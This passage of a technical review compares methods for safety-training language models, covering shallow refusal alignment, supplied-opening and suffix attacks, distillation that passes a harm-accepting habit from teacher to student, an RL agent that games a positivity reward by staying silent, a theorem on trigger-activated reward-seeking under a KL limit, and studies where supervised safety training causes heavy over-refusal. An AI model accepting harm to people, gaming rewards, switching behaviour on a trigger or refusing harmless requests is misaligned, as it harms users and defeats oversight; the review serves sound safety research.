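where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, training pushes that word up with a strength of 0.98. By the end of "I cannot assist with that", the last word may have a probability of 0.95, which leaves a push of only 0.05. But if the training text turns to a refusal after 50 tokens of harmful instructions, the first word of that turn might have a probability of 0.001, and the push is 0.999 despite the late position.

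This agrees better with *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, which attributes the small late gradients to the base model's existing ability to continue the text. It measured the probabilities that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models assigned to the words of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. For both kinds of text, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5.

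The paper's theorem makes the stronger assumption that late tokens have a probability above $1-\epsilon$ for any small $\epsilon$, and it bounds their gradient by a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.14 at a probability of 0.99, but it is 1 at a probability of 0.5, where the bound guarantees no reduction. The measurements therefore support the direction of the explanation, but not the theorem's conclusion that late gradients nearly vanish.

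Training on recovery examples directly tests the two explanations, because it changes the training text but keeps the ordinary sequential loss. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* includes this comparison for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the percentage of answers that are harmful when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer, when an attacker adds an optimized suffix, and after fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset.

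| Training | Supplied opening | Optimized suffix | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 51.0 | 21.4 |
| Recovery examples of Qi and colleagues | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| *Rethinking Deep Alignment* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

Training on recovery examples worked almost as well as the new method. A model trained with a sequential loss can therefore learn to refuse late in an answer if the data contains such refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss is the main obstacle.

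The paper's other evidence is also indirect. The paper defines the gradient at each position but relies mostly on differences between aligned and base models. One such difference is the number of base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After a harmful opening, there were about 45 of them at the first positions and 35 later. If they marked places where safety training had failed, one would expect more of them later. Most were punctuation and formatting, and the comparison paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with the instruction-tuned version of the earlier Llama-3-8B, so some of the differences have nothing to do with safety training.

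The proposed remedy is still of interest because it gives the model a target beyond the aligned reference. The teacher's logits are

$$\ell_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,\ell_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,\ell_{\text{base}}.$$

If a compliant word leads a refusal word by 4 in the base model's logits and by 2 in the aligned model's, it leads by 1.6 in the teacher's. With only these two options, the compliant word's probability falls from 88% in the aligned model to 83% in the teacher. Where the aligned and base models agree, the formula leaves the aligned model's predictions unchanged, so extrapolation alone can't create refusals at the late positions where a shallowly aligned model behaves like its base. In the experiments, the distillation used school mathematics, and a second loss, applied on harmful text, penalized the squared logits of up to 100 tokens that the base model favoured.

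Together, the two losses cut the success rate of supplied openings from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. General abilities barely changed, but none of the reported benchmarks was designed to measure over-refusal.

The method could also restore safety after fine-tuning. Training on Dolly raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful response rate to 25.5%. Matching the original aligned model on GSM8K with KL and then applying the full method lowered the rate to 1.0%. These figures don't show how much of the recovery came from the matching.

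### Faults that a refusal test does not reveal

Distillation can also copy habits that have nothing to do with refusing. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training on 22 short scenarios that each posed a choice between an operational goal and human safety. One version learned to accept harm to people and the other to avoid it. Both then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once and trained students on the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

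In ManagerBench, an agent must choose between its goal and an option that avoids a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. On HarmBench, all three complied with about 5% of harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have judged them equally safe.

The students took on their teachers' tendencies to accept or avoid harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31.0% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the rates were 28.1% and 51.5%. All the students also improved on the knowledge questions. The effect on harm avoidance was weaker with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and Granite showed little difference between them. The students' refusal rates followed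 no consistent pattern, so this kind of transfer does not make a model more or less safe in every respect.

Token-level matching on the student's own text also copied the habit, so on-policy training does not filter out a fault in the reference. Tang and Yen had two students answer 6,943 knowledge questions and trained them with reverse KL from a teacher whose text they never saw. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, the rates were 33.4% and 42.5%.

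To find which tokens carry the habit, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would most likely write different words. These made up about 2% of the tokens and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "outcome". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had no such effect. Paraphrasing all the answers with another model did not remove the gap, whichever student and paraphraser were used. A developer can't expect to spot such a fault by reading the training text.

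### Three attempts at repair

Tang and Yen then tried to undo the harm-accepting habit with further training. Safety SFT trained the students on safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and general DPO trained them on preference pairs for the same prompts. Targeted DPO used new pairs modelled on ManagerBench's choices. Each cell gives two percentages, first for a student of the original Qwen3-32B and then for a student of the harm-accepting version.

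| Student and repair | Harm avoided | Harmful requests answered | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 45.6; 31.0 | 21.0; 20.5 | 54.8; 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety SFT | 3.1; 3.5 | 60.0; 60.0 | 41.6; 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general DPO | 52.1; 39.3 | 7.0; 4.0 | 56.2; 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted DPO | 54.0; 38.9 | 21.5; 22.0 | 56.3; 56.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 44.7; 28.1 | 9.0; 7.0 | 62.3; 64.1 |
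| Granite-4.1-8B, safety SFT | 7.6; 4.1 | 64.5; 61.0 | 36.6; 37.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, general DPO | 72.5; 65.5 | 0.5; 0.5 | 61.9; 62.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, targeted DPO | 62.6; 55.0 | 9.5; 6.0 | 62.7; 63.8 |

Safety SFT made every student much less safe. It also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 13 to 27 points, which suggests that it damaged the models in general. The result is a reason to be cautious about fine-tuning on another model's text, but it is weak evidence against supervised safety training with better answers.

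Both kinds of DPO increased harm avoidance without much loss of knowledge. For Granite, general DPO raised the harm-accepting student's harm avoidance well above the other student's starting level. Part of that increase was general caution, since the student also became less willing to take actions that risked only property. It took them in 75.4% of control scenarios, down from 92.7%, compared with 84.8% after targeted DPO. Targeted DPO did not change how often the students answered harmful requests, so training on pairs about one kind of decision had little effect on another.

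Neither version of DPO removed the teacher's influence. The gap in harm avoidance between the two Granite students shrank from 16.6 to about 7 points, while the gap between the Qwen students stayed at about 13 to 15. A preference objective can therefore improve on a flawed starting model, but a better teacher still produces a safer student.

### Situations the reference has never met

A reference may also be unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that uses reinforcement learning to maximize an imperfect reward. To try to enforce the rule in the paper's title, the agent's developers limit its reverse KL from an imitator, a model trained to predict what trusted people would do.

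An agent that stays close to the imitator may still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The forward KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator scores very well on the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it, but its KL from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

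The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that mixes the predictions of every possible rule, giving more weight to simpler rules. Some of these rules copy the people until a particular event happens and then pursue the reward by any means. If the event has never happened, no amount of data about the people counts against such a rule. If the imitator gives it a weight $w$, every sequence of actions is at least $w$ times as likely under the imitator as under the rule. An agent $\pi$ that follows the rule after the event therefore satisfies

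$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{imitator}}) \le \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

With $w = 1/1000$, the agent can switch permanently to pursuing the reward with a total KL divergence of 6.9 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.007 nats per token. The divergence is smallest when both the reward and the triggering event are simple to describe. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened remain possible for an extraordinarily long time.

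The theorem assumes that the imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable rule and that no computer can run. The result implies danger only if the agent can also find a policy with nearly the highest reward and such a policy is harmful.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the base model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence was a safe way to collect reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence.

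GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the agent with a KL budget of 10 nats 84.7% of the time, and to that of the agent with 20 nats 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average KL per token was lower. This is a practical reason to monitor the KL of whole answers as well as the average per token. The test was small, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of their four runs at 10 nats because the agent had learned too little. Silence was also an odd result of this reward rather than a catastrophe. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether policies with very high reward are generally simple.

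To the objection that no language model resembles their ideal imitator, Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a failure there is a reason for concern as real predictors improve. An aligned reference also differs from their imitator because safety training has lowered its probability of harmful answers, but this helps only on requests to which the training generalizes. If an unfamiliar request raises the reference's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 20%, the KL a model needs to answer harmfully every time falls from 4.61 nats to 1.61.

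The argument also applies more directly to reinforcement learning than to ordinary fine-tuning, since imitating a fixed set of harmless answers involves no search for behaviour that earns a high reward at a low KL. DPO lies in between because it trains on fixed answers, but its target is the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference rather than replacing KL. They prove that limiting total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, would be worse, because the only actions it lets the agent take more often are those with the highest expected reward. Their new reference is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability any model gives it. If one model gives refusing a probability of 0.9 and complying 0.1, and another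 gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the pessimistic probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks a person for help.

If the models considered include the true model of the people being imitated, any agent within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is within the same KL divergence of those people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend using one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

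## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of training

Most studies so far compare a method with ordinary fine-tuning or with other methods of the same kind. Two studies from 2026 compare supervised fine-tuning on safe answers with DPO, using the same models for both. In one, DPO usually restored safety best. In the other, supervised fine-tuning usually led to fewer harmful answers than DPO but made the models refuse many harmless requests.

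### Repairing damaged models

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it to answer harmful questions, then tried to repair every damaged model with the same six. The four supervised methods were LoRA, QLoRA (LoRA on a model stored with 4-bit weights), AdaLoRA (which gives more trainable weights to the matrices that matter most) and IA3 (which only rescales some activations). The two preference methods were DPO and ORPO (which needs no reference model and adds cross-entropy on the chosen answer).

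The main repair data was 950 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. The supervised methods used only the safer answer in each pair, while the preference objectives used both. LoRA and DPO used adapters of the same size, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss, although LoRA's learning rate was nearly seven times higher. Three judge models then voted on the answers to 1,900 unsafe questions.

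Llama originally gave unsafe answers to 35% of these questions, and the six kinds of damage raised that to between 41% and 76%. DPO was the best repair for four of the six damaged Llama models. The exceptions were the two damaged by LoRA and QLoRA, the cases most like ordinary fine-tuning. The same two were the exceptions when the repairs used 500 pairs from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic preference dataset, though repairs generally worked less well with that data.

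Gemma was resistant to most of the damage, and only ORPO made it broadly unsafe, at 80%. LoRA, QLoRA, DPO and ORPO each repaired part of that damage. When Gemma models were still mostly safe, repair with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe.

DPO also reduced general ability the most, measured by average accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. Zhang and colleagues show the size of this loss only in a chart. They call the drop slight in their summary but notable for Llama in their results, while Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. The only large drop they quantify in the text came from supervised training, where repairing a Llama model with LoRA on hh-rlhf lowered its average from 77.5 to 55.8. They attribute this to weaker instruction-following.

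The evaluation did not measure over-refusal, so a repaired model could have scored well partly by refusing too much. DPO used the damaged model as its reference and took its chosen answers from a public dataset, so the repair did not use the original safe model.

### Equal amounts of data

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) started from undamaged released models. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and the rejected answers for DPO were harmful answers that each model had given under attack. Both methods trained LoRA adapters of the same size on a nominal 1,000 examples, half of them harmless.

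The table gives the percentage of 200 adversarial HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully, the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that it refused, and its MT-Bench score for helpfulness. Each cell gives the results before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after DPO.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0; 6.0; 35.5 | 7.2; 66.8; 7.2 | 6.82; 6.43; 6.72 |
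| Mistral-7B | 35.0; 30.5; 28.0 | 11.2; 30.4; 10.8 | 5.94; 5.19; 5.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0; 8.5; 11.0 | 4.4; 32.4; 3.6 | 7.03; 7.06; 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5; 7.5; 11.0 | 8.0; 13.6; 8.0 | 7.04; 6.90; 7.19 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave fewer harmful answers than DPO on three of the four models. The paper's text reports this result for all four, but in its table DPO gave slightly fewer on Mistral. Only the difference on Llama is large. The rate of harmful answers varied by up to 18 points between judges, and Li, Wu and Liu treat differences below 10 points as uncertain.

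The difference in over-refusal is clearer. After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused between 13.6% and 66.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.6% to 10.8% after DPO. But the DPO models refused so few partly because the training barely changed them. Both Qwen models gave harmful answers slightly more often after DPO than before it.

DPO may have changed so little because its learning rate was 40 times lower than the rate for supervised training, though raising it as much as twentyfold did not help on Llama. Across six runs with different seeds and learning rates, DPO's harmful rate stayed between 34.0% and 44.5%. Six supervised runs brought the harmful rate to between 2.5% and 7.0%, but the resulting models refused 46% to 76% of the harmless prompts. DPO's results also depended on the seed, ranging from 20% to 37% across four runs on Mistral with 438 pairs.

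Supervised training on 200 examples instead of 1,000 gave Llama a better balance than DPO did. The model answered 29.5% of the requests harmfully and refused 8.4% of the harmless prompts. Placing Llama Guard 3 in front of the untrained Llama worked better still. This combination answered 10.0% of the requests harmfully and refused 8.0% of the harmless prompts, but it requires running a second 8-billion-parameter model for every request.

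The source of the safe answers also affects over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) reports a matched comparison in which replacing another source's answers with the model's own checked answers cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%. GPT-4o's refusals may therefore have contributed to the high over-refusal rates after supervised training.

DPO does not always keep over-refusal low. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model that had already had supervised safety training. The model became safer, but its accuracy on a test of over-refusal fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after supervised training instead lowered the false refusal rate to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. However, the refusals got worse, with 94% to 95%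 rated low in quality.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The training data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Model family cannot explain it, because both studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before their main experiment, Li, Wu and Liu tried supervised training on the preferred answers from 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the models refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests. A preferred answer in that dataset is less harmful than the alternative, but it often still answers part of the question.

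Zhang and colleagues took their supervised targets from the same dataset. Suppose the preferred answer to a question about making a weapon gives a vague outline, while the rejected one gives exact steps. Supervised training teaches the model to write the outline. DPO uses the contrast between the two answers, which can make the model's answers safer than the outline. Supervised training on clean refusals avoids this problem. Tang and Yen similarly found that supervised training on PKU-SafeRLHF made their student models less safe, while DPO on the same prompts made them safer.

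Repeated rounds of damage and repair with ORPO also suggest that the choice of data matters. One round of repair with hh-rlhf lowered Llama's share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The most effective repair data was the set that had caused the damage, with the labels reversed so that explicit refusals became the preferred answers.

The starting models differed too. A model that answers three quarters of unsafe questions has much safety to regain, while an intact model already refuses most plain harmful requests, and training it on hundreds more refusals can make it refuse harmless ones. Only one of the two studies measured how often its models refused harmless requests. If the damaged models had received the same clean refusals, supervised training might have repaired them better than DPO but also made them refuse too much, though neither study tested this.

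### The comparison that is still missing

Supervised training on refusals differs from token-level matching. In the equal-data comparison, each model's aligned reference was the model itself before training, so matching would have kept it close to its starting point.

Supervised training instead moved Llama far from its starting point. If the XSTest rates came from sampled answers, the rise in refusals of harmless prompts from 7.2% to 66.8% implies a reverse KL of at least 1.1 nats on those prompts. A matching loss that covered such prompts would have resisted this change, so the over-refusal is not evidence against token-level matching.

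Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, do match the aligned reference, as a way of repairing a damaged model. Their method, ROPD, uses two frozen teachers. On harmful prompts, the model learns the aligned reference's next-token probabilities, and on task prompts it learns those of the damaged model, which has the new skill. (Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm has no step in which the model writes new answers.)

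The next table shows their results for models whose training data combined database query-writing examples with 1,500 harmful examples. It covers the case where the damage, the repair and the test all used the model's usual chat format. The constrained loss of Qi and colleagues serves here as a repair, although its main purpose is to prevent damage.

| Model | Harmful answers, % (original; damaged; ROPD; constrained loss) | Correct queries, % (damaged; ROPD; constrained loss) |
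|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7; 62.1; 2.4; 6.3 | 61.1; 62.6; 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3; 61.6; 7.9; 30.3 | 69.6; 69.6; 64.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4; 63.3; 5.3; 28.7 | 69.3; 68.9; 63.4 |

ROPD brought all three models close to their original safety without losing the new skill. The comparison did not include DPO or any other preference objective, and neither did the tests of PACT by Wang and colleagues. SafeGrad's ablation compares KL only with training on written refusals.

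*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both kinds of training together. The teacher is a copy of the model with a "refusal direction" added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. The student writes its own answers to harmful requests, and a reverse KL term pulls its probabilities for 50 safety tokens towards the teacher's.

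They compared this with two preference methods, BFPO and DPO-Mix. DPO-Mix trains on equal shares of helpfulness and safety pairs. Each cell below gives the average percentage of harmful answers over seven tests, followed by the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Before | SafeSteer | DPO-Mix | BFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9; 71.7 | 0.9; 71.4 | 1.7; 67.1 | 1.1; 71.5 |
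| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6; 68.9 | 1.5; 69.2 | 8.9; 61.4 | 3.8; 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3; 63.6 | 4.1; 62.9 | 4.4; 61.6 | 5.3; 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8; 63.6 | 3.5; 63.2 | 15.8; 61.2 | 2.5; 63.0 |

Every model was safer after training with SafeSteer than with DPO-Mix, but BFPO produced the safest Llama-3-8B of these methods. DPO-Mix left two models less safe than they were before training. Its lower general scores came mainly from AlpacaEval, where Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 96.2% to 79.3%. The same model's accuracy on GSM8K rose.

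The conditions were very unequal. SafeSteer used 100 harmful requests, while the two preference methods used the full dataset. The teacher was a deliberately more cautious model rather than the aligned reference. The main comparison also did not measure over-refusal.

Minimising SafeSteer's loss does not make the student match its teacher exactly either. The loss sums $p\log(p/q)$ over only the 50 tokens, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. Each term is lowest at $p = q/e$, so the loss as written pushes the student to give each safety token about 37% of the teacher's probability.

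Two other studies use both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but the loss is not all that differs between their training runs. *SafeEvo* (2026) trains each loss on a different dataset, and the NEST experiments of Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues start each from a different kind of model. No published experiment appears to keep the prompts, the damaged model and the aligned reference fixed while changing only whether the model learns from the reference's token probabilities or from pairs containing the reference's answers.

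None of these studies trained a model larger than 9 billion parameters with both kinds of objective. Li, Wu and Liu attacked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but did not train it. Evidence from larger models covers each kind separately. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used DPO on models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty on a 32-billion-parameter model.

### What each method costs to run

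Both kinds of training need a frozen model to score text, but they differ in how much of that model's output the developer must store. The table assumes 1,000 prompts, 200-token answers, a 128,000-token vocabulary and 4 bytes per stored number.

| Training | Answers per prompt | Frozen-model passes per prompt | Storage that replaces those passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | None needed |
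| Constrained loss | 1 | 1 | 0.8 MB |
| Matching the 50 most likely tokens | 1 | 1 | 80 MB |
| Matching the whole vocabulary | 1 | 1 | 102 GB |
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 0.008 MB |
| ORPO | 2 | 0 | None needed |

DPO has the least overhead from the reference model when that model's values are stored, but it still trains on two answers per prompt. Matching the whole vocabulary usually requires running the frozen model at every step, because storing all the probabilities would take too much space. ROPD avoids most of this by keeping the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens and combining the rest into one.

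A frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. ROPD's two teachers would double that if both stayed in memory. A developer who fine-tunes the aligned reference with LoRA can avoid the extra copy, because switching off the adapter turns the model back into the reference. This works for both DPO and token-level matching. It does not work for repairing a damaged model whose adapter is already merged into the weights, unless the developer also has the original.

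In the repairs by Zhang and colleagues, DPO took considerably longer than supervised training, and ORPO took only slightly longer. Both preference objectives used less memory than most of the supervised methods, which is surprising for DPO. The supervised and preference runs used different software libraries with default settings, so the memory differences may come more from those settings than from the losses.

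Obtaining the pairs can take more work than training on them. Li, Wu and Liu had 5,384 harmful training requests, but each DPO pair needed a harmful answer from the model and a judge to confirm that it was harmful. They obtained 1,633 pairs from Mistral and only 438 from Qwen3, which is safer. Matching on harmful prompts requires no rejected answers, but some versions need a judge during training. Goel and colleagues, for example, use a critic to set the weight of the KL penalty.

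Sampling answers during training also slows it down. Writing a 200-token answer takes 200 consecutive steps, while a frozen model can score the finished answer in one pass. SafeSteer samples eight answers per prompt, and OPSA, the on-policy method of Fu and colleagues, also needs a frozen teacher to score each new answer. The developer can't compute these scores in advance because the answers don't exist yet. DPO on fixed pairs avoids this extra work, unless the developer samples new pairs as the model changes.

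Preference training can weight individual tokens without much extra computation. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to compare the two answers in a pair and use its attention to set each token's weight. This adds two forward passes per example but doesn't need a separately trained model.
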